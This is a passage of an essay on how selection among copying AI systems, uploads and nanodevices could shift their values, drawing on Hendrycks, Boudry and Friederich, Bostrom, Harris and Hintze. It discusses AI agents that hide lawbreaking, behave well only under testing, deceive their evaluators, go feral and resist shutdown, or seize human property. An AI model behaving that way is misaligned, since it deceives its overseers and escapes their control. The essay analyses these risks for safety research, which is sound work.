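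Bostrom's other example, Hanson's account of interstellar colonisation, needs no mutation. A type of colonist that is very rare at the start eventually dominates the frontier. The colonists may gain hardly any complexity along the way, because selection only has to spread a type that already exists.

Several of Yudkowsky's conclusions still hold after this reply. Competition among replicators does not guarantee noticeable selection. A device that saves a hundred-thousandth of a second will not become noticeably more common, and blind evolution will not give accurately copied nanodevices complex new abilities during a few hundred generations of growth. A full world in which nobody dies or loses resources will change little. But a growing population's values are still not protected, because a strong wish to make copies may be present from the start. Encryption would not remove that wish, because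 it protects whatever the original instructions contain.

Designers also make cumulative selection less important. Once they have built a complex trait, one-step selection can spread it as easily as a simple one. If an AI company releases a new system and customers prefer it to rival systems, the system can spread without its abilities first having to evolve over thousands of generations.

### Competition among AI developers

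In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that this kind of competition will produce selfish AI systems. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in fitness. AI systems vary because companies, armies and private users want different things from them. They resemble earlier systems because developers modify existing models, reuse their designs and training data, or imitate them. They differ in fitness because people adopt and copy systems more when they are, or seem, more useful.

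Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. A system that puts a person out of work by doing the job more cheaply often counts as selfish under this definition. Much of the selfishness he predicts would therefore be ordinary commercial success, and a reader can accept his prediction without expecting AI systems to care about their own survival.

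Hendrycks illustrates the more worrying kind with two companies. One tells its AI agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it, so it will generally perform better. Rivals copy the successful agent or lose business. As the agents prove reliable, managers stop checking their work and give them vaguer goals, bank accounts and control over other agents. Eventually the agents design their own successors, and people have less say over what the next generation is like. Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

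That would be enough generations to meet Yudkowsky's requirement, but Hendrycks says little about how strong selection would be in each one. An agent willing to break the law gains an advantage only when it can conceal a profitable crime. Suppose this happens in one task out of a thousand, and the crime doubles what the task earns. The agent then earns 0.1 per cent more on average. If customers ordered copies in proportion to earnings, the ratio of its copies to its law-abiding rival's would take about 690 generations to double. But customers may all choose whichever agent ranks first in a comparison, and then even a tiny lead could win most of the market in a single generation. The strength of selection therefore depends as much on how people choose between agents as on how much the agents differ.

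### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich agree in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Their counterexample is dogs, which have met the same conditions for thousands of years. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many offspring they leave, but breeders have usually killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. Many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. In terms of Price's equation, the dispute is over the sign of the covariance between selfishness and the number of copies a system leaves. Selection makes selfishness more common only if selfish systems leave more copies, and the people who decide which systems to copy mostly want helpful ones.

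In "The Selfish Machine?", Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His three conditions cover deliberate breeding as well as blind competition in the wild, but his prediction of selfishness holds only for blind competition. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations along several dimensions according to how closely they resemble typical biological evolution. AI systems are some distance from the typical case because developers take ideas from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, and often make large, planned changes instead of small random ones. These differences make gradual, cumulative evolution a poor model of AI development, but they do less to prevent a single round of selection. If a trait is profitable, borrowing between companies may spread it faster than inheritance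 could.

Boudry and Friederich consider control over reproduction the most important difference. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people decide which of them breed. By this standard, AI systems were still domesticated when they wrote, since people decided which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Domestication can still produce dangerous traits, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for killing. In a shorter version of *The Selfish Machine* from February 2025, Boudry adds that even hostile governments would not want weapons that could turn on their makers. He also points out that companies had been so eager to suppress offensive behaviour in chatbots that some customers found the chatbots boring.

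Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition need not change this if customers and regulators reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition between operators to erode standards. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers do not fully understand how it works. But for most of history, breeders did not understand genetics either. Their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous, but they were still choosing deliberately.

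### How free are the breeders?

Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection in an appendix to his paper. His best answer is that the people who choose between AI systems are under competitive pressure too. A company may prefer a more scrupulous agent and still buy a more profitable one because its rivals have done so. Hendrycks therefore sees little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection in this case. If one developer breeds selfishness out of its systems and this makes them less competitive, another developer can sell the systems the first refused to make. He adds that people may come to depend on a system before they discover what is wrong with it, and that replacing it may then be as hard as shutting down the internet to build a more secure one.

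The airline example only partly answers this, because passengers choose safe airlines to avoid dying in a crash themselves. When an AI agent breaks the law without being caught, its owner keeps the profit and somebody else bears the loss, so the owner has no selfish reason to choose a more honest agent. Liability laws and inspections can supply a reason, as Boudry and Friederich say, but only for misconduct that somebody detects. Selection will probably favour some scruples and not others, since customers will quickly reject an agent that steals from them but may be happy with one that steals from other people on their behalf.

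Hendrycks also doubts that developers can select against traits they cannot see. An agent that understands how people judge it could behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is close to circular, since an agent would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if the deception developed over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers managing to stop it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

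This is a fair reply to the claim that natural selection would create selfishness from nothing, but it is less effective against the claim that selection would spread selfishness that had arisen for some other reason, such as a mistake in training. If a few selfish systems can conceal their selfishness and perform slightly better than the rest, customers will copy them without any gradual build-up. Boudry and Friederich set aside disasters that involve no such build-up because they think natural selection would not be to blame. They use the term to mean cumulative selection, much as Yudkowsky did, and Bostrom's point about the broken switch applies to them too.

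Domestication also leaves room for selection among the owners of AI systems. Suppose every system does exactly what its owner wants. Owners who use their systems to accumulate as much as possible will still tend to grow richer than those who use them to write music or run hospitals at a loss. Over time, a larger share of resources could go toward acquiring more, even if no AI system becomes selfish. Boudry and Friederich say that in domesticated evolution everything depends on the desires of the breeders, but they do not examine how competition might change which breeders have the most influence.

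Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become selfish and domineering, and resist being switched off, if they "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision. They would expect this if such systems varied and competed for money and computing time over many generations. Even then, they think highly intelligent systems might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind evolution. Such planning could keep values stable in a single system or a group with shared aims. Among many systems with different aims, those that planned for faster growth would still come to outnumber the rest while there was room to grow, even if every system planned its descendants perfectly.

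## How values change from one generation to the next

Preserving a lineage's values requires guarding against several kinds of change. A copy may differ from its original by accident. An agent may start as an exact copy and then learn or grow into something different. It may redesign itself, or design a successor, and produce values it did not intend. Lineages with different values may also grow at different rates, which shifts the population's values even if no agent changes. In Price's equation, the covariance term measures this last kind of change, and the term for differences between agents and their copies measures the other three.

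### Errors in copying

Bacteria miscopy about one DNA letter in a billion, according to the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005). A replicator that copied a billion bits of instructions equally well would make one error per copy on average. The simplest protection is to store the instructions three times and, wherever the versions disagree, follow the two that match. A bit then goes wrong only if two versions fail in the same place, which has a probability of about 3 in 10¹⁸. Only about one new replicator in 300 million would contain an error.

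Tom Schneider (1991) of the US National Cancer Institute thought error-correcting codes were a better method than comparing copies. In the sci.nanotech newsgroup thread *Hardware Error Checking*, he pointed out that radiation and heat will always damage some of the stored instructions, but that a good code can repair the damage. One well-known code adds three check bits to every four bits of data. Each check bit records whether a particular group of three data bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. If any one of the seven bits flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one it was. Storing the four bits three times also protects them against one error, but takes twelve bits instead of seven. Schneider cited Claude Shannon's theorem that codes can make errors as rare as one likes, provided they include enough redundancy for the amount of noise.

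A replicator can also check its instructions for damage before using them. A checksum is a short number calculated from a long file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. Freitas and Merkle describe using one as an activation key. Before building anything, the machine recalculates the checksum, and if the result is wrong, it stops, marks itself for disposal or destroys itself. A 256-bit checksum has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the probability that a random change leaves it the same is about 10⁻⁷⁷.

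Encryption, which Yudkowsky favoured for nanodevices, does much the same thing without a separate check. The device must decode its instructions before it can follow them, so a single flipped bit stops it from working at all. A contributor to the 1991 newsgroup discussion credited the idea to Ralph Merkle. A simpler method might be enough for uploads. Bostrom suggests verifying several times that a copy is identical to its original before running it.

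Sushil Louis (1992), in the thread *Evolution and nanotech* on the same newsgroup, objected that low error rates are not enough. However rarely mutations occur, a growing population becomes more likely to contain a mutant, so he thought safety also required small populations. The risk does grow with the population, but a long checksum keeps it extremely small. Suppose nanodevices multiplied until they weighed as much as the Earth, and every one of their 6 × 10⁴² sets of instructions suffered random damage. The chance that even one damaged set would match its checksum is about 1 in 2 × 10³⁴.

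As a further safeguard, designers can choose machines that nearly always break when slightly changed. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* reproduces Drexler's summary of his argument that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates, and sometimes benefits from, small, uncoordinated changes to its structure. Organisms meet this condition, but machines whose parts must fit together exactly usually do not. The Foresight Institute's *organic vs machine evolution* notes, however, that variation happens in the instructions, so even a machine with rigid parts could evolve if small changes to its instructions tended to describe other machines that work.

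The form of the instructions therefore affects how much they can change between generations. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted his self-reproducing machines to be able to evolve, so he recommended giving them a list of building steps instead of a description of the finished machine. Changing an early step can alter the whole result, while changing a late one adjusts a detail, so changes to the list produce a wide range of variations. Freitas and Merkle prefer the description of the finished machine because, for safety, they want to make evolution harder. They also describe Merkle's design for a central transmitter that broadcasts the instructions to devices, each of which stores only the few it needs until the next broadcast and so has almost none of its own to pass on.

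These measures work only if designers choose to use them. The programmer Nick Szabo, whom Louis quoted, thought it was easy to design a machine that cannot evolve, but he expected somebody to build evolving machines anyway, "just for a neat hack". Freitas and Merkle foresee a more serious temptation to build them, because evolving hardware may gain new abilities faster than engineers can plan them.

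### Faults that pass from device to device

All these methods protect the instructions, but a device can also inherit flaws from the machine that built it. Yudkowsky's faulty robot arm was one example, and Freitas and Merkle quote a similar warning from Chris Phoenix, a writer on nanotechnology. A checksum can't detect these flaws because the instruction file is intact.

Yudkowsky compared such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way without any change to the DNA. A fault can be inherited only if it leaves the device working and reliably reproduces itself in whatever the device builds. Most defects will fail at least one of these requirements. A faulty arm is also very unlikely to give a machine a new goal. It could more easily disable something, such as the circuit that makes the device stop copying, and Bostrom's example of the broken switch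 showed that one such failure may be enough.

To catch these faults, somebody has to inspect the finished device as well as its instructions. Broadcasting the instructions would not help, since a defective arm would still execute correct instructions badly. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben consider a more drastic remedy for machines that would build an industrial base on the Moon, which is to have a central factory make all the machines so that none makes another. A faulty arm in the factory might still spoil thousands of machines, but they would have no offspring to inherit the fault. However, this would give up exponential growth, which was the reason for wanting self-replicating machines.

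Uploads and AI programs are less exposed to this problem, because the computer that runs them usually copies them and has no part in their design. But an AI system that builds successors with its own software tools could have a similar problem. A flaw in one of those tools might reappear in every successor built with it, and in the next version of the tool itself.

### Learning and growth

Even an exactly copied upload that passes every check will go on learning, and Bostrom gives several reasons why its values might change. Uploads might exchange mental modules, such as those for mathematics or language, and a new combination of modules might behave in ways that none of them did before. New or improved mental capacities could interact unpredictably with old ones. Ordinary maturing or new ideas from other agents might bring out a single-minded desire for growth that was not apparent when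 the copy was made.

Bostrom doubts that a society could prevent all such changes unless it banned experimentation, enhancement and social reform, and he thinks such a fossilised society would be undesirable in itself. Ellery and Eiben face the same difficulty with a much simpler machine. They want to fix the settings of their robots' neural circuits so that the robots cannot learn, but no two printed circuits are exactly alike, so each needs some adjustment after printing.

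Learning need not favour any particular values. Some agents might lose their taste for art while others acquire one. Bostrom requires that at least as many agents move towards eudaemonic values as move away from them. Suppose that 1 per cent of eudaemonic agents lose those values in each generation, while 0.1 per cent of the others gain them. Even if both kinds produce the same number of copies, the eudaemonic share will fall until it levels off at about 9 per cent, when as many agents gain the values as lose them. If the two rates were the same, the share would settle at half. Nobody knows what the rates would be for uploads, and Bostrom does not estimate them.

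A lineage could limit value drift by making every new copy from the same archived file. Each copy would start with the founder's values, but also with only the founder's skills, because nothing earlier copies had learned would be passed on. A firm that restarted its agents from a ten-year-old file would have to retrain them in everything that had happened since, while its competitors copied their most experienced agents.

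### Safety pacts

Agents that redesign themselves can choose when to do so, which lets them take precautions first. In a footnote, Bostrom proposes "safety pacts", in which an agent, before changing itself, gives others it trusts the power to undo the change if they believe it has altered the agent in a way the agent would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could give this power to an unchanged copy of itself, which would watch the transformation and be able to reverse it within a set period.

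The pact makes good use of copying, since no one can apply an agent's old values better than another agent that still has them. But the overseer may struggle to judge a mind that has become much cleverer, particularly if the new mind wants to keep the change. The overseer also needs enough control over the hardware to restore the old version against the new one's wishes. Some changes might not show their effects until the period for reversing them has ended.

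Another problem is that small changes can add up. Freitas and Merkle report Pavel Luksha's distinction between resembling one's parent and resembling one's original ancestor. If each overseer is a copy made just before the latest change, it compares the new agent only with that agent's parent. If every overseer accepts a change that preserves 99 per cent of the agent's priorities, as little as 37 per cent of the founder's priorities might remain after 100 changes, although no overseer approved a large departure. An overseer copied from the founder would notice the accumulated change, but it would be 100 redesigns behind the agent it was supposed to judge.

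A pact uses computer time and forbids some improvements, so lineages without one may grow faster, at least if they avoid ruining themselves. Bostrom presents pacts only as an idea worth exploring, and they protect only the lineages that adopt them.

### A theory of AIs that design their successors

Deliberate redesign also requires different mathematics from blind mutation. The usual model of biological evolution allows a limited number of types, each of which mutates at random into others and can mutate back. Most mutations are harmful, so a type's long-term success depends on both how many offspring it has and how well they keep its advantages. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) illustrates this with types scattered around a peak of high fitness. If two traits matter, and a typical mutation moves offspring as far as the peak is wide, the population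 grows at 38 per cent of the rate of its fittest type. With ten traits, it grows at less than 1 per cent of that rate. Types around a lower but broader peak may therefore outcompete those around a higher, narrower one, an effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest" and have confirmed in experiments with viruses.

For AIs, Harris replaces random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Branches lead from each program to the successors it might design, each with a fixed probability, and never back to an earlier program. People cannot choose which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants receive. This amount is the program's fitness.

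Success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If F₀ is a program's own fitness, F₁ the average fitness of its immediate successors, F₂ that of their successors and so on, the lineage exponent is

g = lim (F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₜ₋₁)^(1/t) as t → ∞.

A lineage's long-run growth rate is the average factor by which it multiplies in each generation. Suppose that one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. The first lineage triples in the first generation and then stops growing. The second overtakes it in the third generation and makes up 95 per cent of their combined population after ten. An AI that is excellent at its job but poor at designing successors will therefore lose to a mediocre one that designs them well.

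Without further assumptions, fitness can decline to zero, for example if each program designs just one successor, slightly worse than itself. To rule this out, Harris assumes that every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and makes only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, Harris proves that the average fitness of the population approaches the highest value that any program on the tree can reach or come arbitrarily close to.

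The proof depends on locked copies preserving a good design once it has appeared, whatever its other descendants turn out like. Unlocked programs lose at least a fraction η of their growth to locked copies in every generation. If η is 1 per cent, the unlocked part of the population can grow at no more than 99 per cent of the maximum rate. After 1,000 generations, a locked lineage growing at the maximum rate will have outgrown it by a factor of more than 20,000. Evolution among self-designing programs therefore eventually produces a population made up almost entirely of locked copies, which no longer redesign themselves. The theorem describes only this distant limit and gives no estimate of how many generations it takes to come close.

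Harris also offers a weaker condition, under which each program has some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. This sets a minimum for long-run growth, but average fitness may rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not rule this out, because very successful new programs may repeatedly outgrow all the existing locked copies while most of their own successors fail.

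In the model, an agent's values matter only so far as they affect its fitness. A program that cares about art and one that cares about nothing will do equally well if people give their descendants equal computing power. Locking preserves both programs' values but gives neither an advantage over the other. If a program locks in its values while its fitness is below the maximum, it will keep those values, but its share of the population will still fall towards zero.

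Harris examines one harmful trait, deception of the people who evaluate AI systems. In this version of the model, fitness is the sum of contributions from real ability and from deception, and a program passes on the two independently. With locking and limited fitness, the population approaches the maximum of both. If ability can earn at most 10 units of computing power and deception at most 3, the most successful programs will earn all 13. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Programs might still cheat on the tests, but skill at fooling people would no longer help them.

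The result depends on the two traits being independent. If deceptive programs each lost 4 units of ability, each would earn 9 in total and lose to an honest program earning 10. If they lost only 1 unit, each would earn 12 and win. The model gives no evidence about which case is more realistic.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form alliances, or change how they design successors in response to competitors or people. They also cannot merge or borrow code, although AI developers do this constantly. The model covers only programs running on computers that people control, not programs that have escaped supervision and acquire computing power for themselves.

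### Experiments with self-replicating language models

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested what replicating AI programs inherit and what they lose. The study mostly used tiny language models, programs that predict text piece by piece, and ran them in an isolated environment without network access. Each model wrote a text that served as its genome, and training on that text produced its offspring. The models chose each character with some randomness, so they occasionally made mistakes, which acted as mutations.

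Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and found that 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The rest could not reproduce, since nearly any error in a genome made of computer code breaks it. When he added text that the program ignored, harmless mutations could survive. In one model, the word "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring inherited the mistake.

Hintze tested whether selection could improve copying by starting a population of 100 models from a deliberately poor replicator. Only 5.5 per cent of its offspring were exact copies. Each model received the same amount of computing power and could use whatever was left after its own training to produce offspring. In three of the early generations, no more than 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. But after 16 generations the proportion of exact copies had reached 92 per cent, mainly because two mutations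 that improved the models' training had spread to every surviving lineage.

An earlier version of this experiment rewarded speed instead. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring was extremely fast, so it supplied 99 of the 100 parents of the next generation. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out.

Hintze then gave three lineages extra material to carry. One received a short story, which its programs copied but never used. After 300 generations, the story had lost its title and 40 per cent of its length, and its meaning had moved steadily away from the original, according to a standard measure of similarity. Another lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. Over 300 generations, 26 facts mutated, and the final model answered 84 of the questions correctly. Each fact had about a 0.1 per cent chance of changing per generation, and at that rate half would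 change after about 700 generations.

The last lineage carried a strategy for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, and only the score in this game determined which offspring continued the lineage. It went from getting fewer than half the blocks right to playing perfectly in 107 generations, but its copying mechanism deteriorated. An early mutation doubled the computing power needed for many of its copies, and nothing corrected this because computing power did not affect the score.

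The story and the facts are reasonable stand-ins for values that do not help a lineage reproduce, but they disappeared for different reasons. Selection favoured deletions from the story because copying it took computing power, and copies that used less counted as fitter in that experiment. The facts accumulated errors because selection did not remove models that had lost them. Error correction would have preserved the facts, but not the story once a shorter version had appeared, because the lineage with the shorter version would have copied it just as accurately. Hintze ran only one lineage of each kind, so the exact rates may not mean much.

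Further experiments showed that selection can eliminate copying errors. In these experiments, the models directly passed on the numbers that determine their behaviour, with small random changes, instead of rebuilding them from a text. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Scores in the block game rose from 50 per cent to at most about 60 per cent and then stalled, and at the highest mutation rate most populations died out as harmful mutations accumulated. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the step that made the random changes, so the programs began to copy themselves perfectly. These programs took over because none of their offspring were defective. Harris had assumed that some programs would produce locked copies, and in Hintze's populations such copies arose on their own.

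Hintze also tested how well a model can pass on its knowledge by generating text for a new model to learn from. The parent was a language model with 600 million parameters, small by commercial standards but far larger than the others. A new model of the same design learned to imitate it from the text. The new model soon copied the replication instructions almost exactly but learned much less of everything else. After training on about two billion words and word fragments, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. It retained more of the facts its parent was most confident about. Hintze ran this process for one full generation and expects each further generation to lose more, though more training would narrow the gap.

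An AI system that can copy its own file doesn't need to teach its successor in this way, since copying the file loses nothing. But if the successor has a new design, the system may be unable to transfer its old file and have to teach instead. In that case, the values it rarely expresses may be among the first lost, even if it aims to preserve them all.

### Perfect copies of a mixed population

A lineage could solve all these problems by copying itself without error, learning without changing its priorities, and approving only redesigns that its founder would have accepted. Even if its own values stayed the same, the overall mix of values in the population could still change. Suppose that one millionth of all wealth belongs to agents who reinvest everything and grow by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 1 per cent. After about 1,400 years the two groups will be equally rich,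 although every agent still has the values it started with.

Bostrom thinks that preventing mutations would be useless, since some people would want to multiply as fast as possible from the start, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. Perfect copying could keep a population's values fixed if every member descended from one carefully chosen founder, or from several who multiplied at the same rate. But in a mixed population, it would preserve those who want to multiply fastest along with everyone else.

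Preventing copying errors may even help keen copiers. In the earlier example from Price's equation, their share fell only because some of their copies turned out reluctant. If engineers eliminated such errors, that share would rise in every generation.

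## Which traits competition would favour

When one type multiplies faster than others, all its traits become more common, including any that do nothing to help it multiply. Among uploads free to copy themselves, a strong wish for copies would spread. Bostrom describes two more drastic scenarios, one in which competition eliminates consciousness and another in which it leaves conscious workers with nothing to enjoy. He offers both as possibilities that give reason to doubt the "Panglossian" view that evolution will lead somewhere good because it has done so up to now.

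### Minds that rent their faculties

In the first scenario, uploads make many copies of themselves. Neuroscience and AI advance until engineers can isolate the part of an upload that does arithmetic or understands language and connect it to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which encourages further standardisation. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts and a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it can pay an executive module to read its goals and manage its affairs.

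Renting can save money because most faculties are idle much of the time. Suppose a mind costs 100 units an hour to run, including 10 for a language faculty it uses only a tenth of the time. If ten such minds share one faculty, each pays 1 unit for it instead of 10, so sharing is cheaper as long as connecting to the faculty costs each mind less than 9 units. At subsistence wages, a saving of a few per cent lets minds that share underbid those that don't. Bostrom compares uploads who keep all their faculties to people who knit their own cardigans.

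The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. We usually assume that a company has no experiences beyond those of the people in it. A network of modules might be like a company with no people, and so have no experiences at all.

Bostrom accepts that the most efficient arrangement might instead be a bundle about as complex as a human mind, for example if a language module worked well only with an arithmetic module and an executive made to fit it. But he sees no strong reason to expect this. The human bundle may be the best one only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy single modules or exchange signals with other brains at high speed. Nobody knows whether the arrangements that replaced it would be conscious.

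Unconscious labour would not in itself mean that human values had lost. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' love determines its purpose. Similarly, a faithful executive module would spend some of an upload's income on keeping the upload conscious, if the upload wanted that. Bostrom's scenario therefore requires owners who do not care enough about their own consciousness to pay for it, or who do pay and fall behind those who don't. Owners might also lose it gradually, by giving up one small faculty after another, with no single loss big enough to make them refuse.

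### Work without leisure

In Bostrom's second scenario, uploads remain conscious but do nothing except work. Our ancestors were inclined towards humour, love, sport and art because those inclinations helped them survive and reproduce, but the same inclinations might not help uploads. Bostrom suggests that the fittest worker might be one that works without a break at dull, repetitive tasks.

Suppose uploads who work 24 hours a day have driven pay down until a day's wages just cover a day's computer rent. An upload that takes four hours off earns only 83 per cent of its rent, and must make up the rest from savings or stop running. If the break made it 20 per cent more productive for the remaining 20 hours, it would lose nothing. Human workers need rest to stay productive, but engineers might find a way to remove that need from uploads.

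Even constant work need not be miserable. Work may be unpleasant partly because modern careers take decades to bring rewards, while human minds evolved to care about the near future. An upload altered to care more about distant results might enjoy its job and be no less productive. Selection does not act against pleasure that leaves an agent equally competitive. This would preserve happiness, but not friendship or art unless the work involved them.

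A capacity for fun might also need few resources to keep, since the instructions for it would probably take up a tiny part of an intelligent mind. Agents could carry those instructions unused through a period of intense competition and return to them later. That period might end once the agents had turned all nearby matter into efficient computers and launched all the probes they wanted, since further work would then gain them little.

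Suppose the unused capacity reduces a lineage's growth by a thousandth of one per cent per generation. Over 200 doublings, enough to fill many galaxies with small devices, the lineage would fall behind by only 0.2 per cent. In a full world with continual turnover, however, its size relative to its rivals would halve about every 69,000 generations. The story that Hintze's language models carried but never used disappeared in a similar way, because shorter versions took fewer resources to copy. Agents with hostile neighbours might also never be able to stop working safely.

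### Play and art as signals

Play and art might survive for another reason. Our Stone Age ancestors probably danced and told jokes too, so contraception and modern wealth cannot explain why people do these things. A common explanation is that displays that take a lot of time or energy are hard-to-fake signals. Only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. If uploads needed to convince partners or customers of their abilities, they might keep writing poetry to show how clever they were.

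Bostrom doubts that extravagant displays would survive competition among uploads. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads might still need to impress allies or frighten rivals, but advanced agents could probably do so with fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's expensive watch. Similarly, an auditor could inspect an upload's mind directly or test a copy of it. Honest uploads could then prove themselves without wasting resources, while dishonest ones would still find it hard to fake a good result.

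Not every surviving display would be worth having. For example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest publicly destroyed great quantities of their own wealth at potlatch ceremonies. Bostrom leaves open whether future signals would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak.

His point about auditors is the most persuasive, though it depends on what auditors can measure. They could test an upload's arithmetic in seconds, but they might find it much harder to establish its originality or its loyalty over many years. Agents might keep using displays to prove such qualities, though the displays might not be beautiful.

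### Human values as products of competition

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the transcript of a talk. He points out that human values evolved under harsh competition. Affection helps animals keep allies, play and curiosity help them learn, and anger deters others from cheating them. Millidge thinks that traits mostly decay at random when competition eases, so he does not think our values came from an easy life.

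Competition need not make all competitors alike. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced all the others. An organism that puts more energy into one ability has less for the rest, which favours specialists. As a species becomes more common, others also gain more by specialising against it. Uploads and AI programs might remain varied for the same reasons, though even a varied population could have nothing we would call values.

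Bostrom argues that even if life died out on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, before any intelligent observers appeared, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long record of progress. The fact that competition produced us is therefore weak evidence that it usually produces beings like us. Species in which cooperation evolved independently provide better evidence, since many of them had no part in our ancestry.

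However, those species evolved under conditions that artificial agents might not share. Millidge thinks that recognisable values require agents of roughly equal power who deal with one another repeatedly, remember past dealings and gain from trade. They must also be unable to work out every time whether cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. Agents that could read one another's minds would have little use for values that guard against deceit. Very intelligent agents might calculate exactly when to betray a partner, and so cooperate without being honest in the usual sense. Some agents might merge instead of trading.

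Good values could also be a direct disadvantage, as they are for Hendrycks's law-abiding agent. Carlsmith adds that an agent that never asks whether its methods cause suffering may act sooner than one that does. These advantages do not depend on effort, so an upload could give up all its leisure and still lose to a less scrupulous rival.

### Choosing the docile

Uploads might start with very unequal power. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that the people copied would be a tiny, carefully chosen sample of humanity. In two posts on the blog Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that they would be unusually docile. In his review of the book, he described them as humble workaholics with little private life, who serve their employers without complaint. In his second post, he added that owners would find docile slaves more profitable because they would not have to spend money frightening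 them into obedience.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that he had read up on the economics of slavery and still saw no reason to expect all uploads to be slaves, and even less reason to expect them to be too docile to have human personalities. He also thought control might be difficult in practice, and pointed to how little control shareholders have over large companies.

A single round of selection is enough for Caplan's argument, since some people are already docile and hard-working. How strongly firms would select for docility probably depends on the job. A company might want obedient clerks, but a very submissive inventor or negotiator might be bad at the work. The argument also depends on someone other than the upload deciding whether to copy it. If uploads could copy themselves and keep their earnings, ambition might spread faster than obedience.

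If Caplan is right, docile uploads could make up nearly 100 per cent of the population and own nothing. Their owners' values would still determine what happened to the world's resources. Caplan believes that this docility would keep humans safe, and he shows how dangerous less docile uploads could be. Uploads might run so fast that about a hundred generations passed in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, they would have about a 40 per cent chance of doing so within that year. To keep the risk below 1 per cent over a human century, the chance per generation would have to be about one in a million. Selecting for docility might greatly reduce the danger, but it would have to be extraordinarily reliable to remove it.

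### Superorganisms

Copying also makes possible a stronger loyalty than obedience to an owner. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He calls such groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for ant and bee colonies.

Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology, helps to explain why copying makes this loyalty cheap. A gene for self-sacrifice tends to spread if

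rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the altruist gives up, b is the number its relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the relative must gain more than twice what the altruist loses. For exact copies r is 1, and any net gain is enough. A deleted upload may also lose very little. If its file was saved an hour earlier, only an hour of experience disappears.

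Many people might accept deletion on these terms. In a survey cited by Shulman, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An upload with similar opinions might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death, knowing that other copies would carry on their projects. Even a selfish upload has a reason to make its copies loyal to one another, because before it divides it cares equally about both of its futures.

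Loyal copies could be far more productive than ordinary uploads. A superorganism could save a worker's file when the worker was rested and focused, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete that copy afterwards. If an ordinary upload averages a third of its peak output over a day that includes sleep, the superorganism would get three times as much work from the same computer. Competition could then push the price of a given amount of work down to a third of what the ordinary upload needs to cover its rent. Uploads that lived on wages would have to join such a group or stop running, though those with enough property could live on the income from it.

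A superorganism could also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies of a worker, keep the best-performing copy and delete the rest. Hanson, in a comment on Caplan's Econlib review, argued against deleting workers too readily because in many jobs they gradually learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. Shulman suggests saving a new file once a worker has learned what it needs. The new file would preserve the worker's skills, but also any change in its values.

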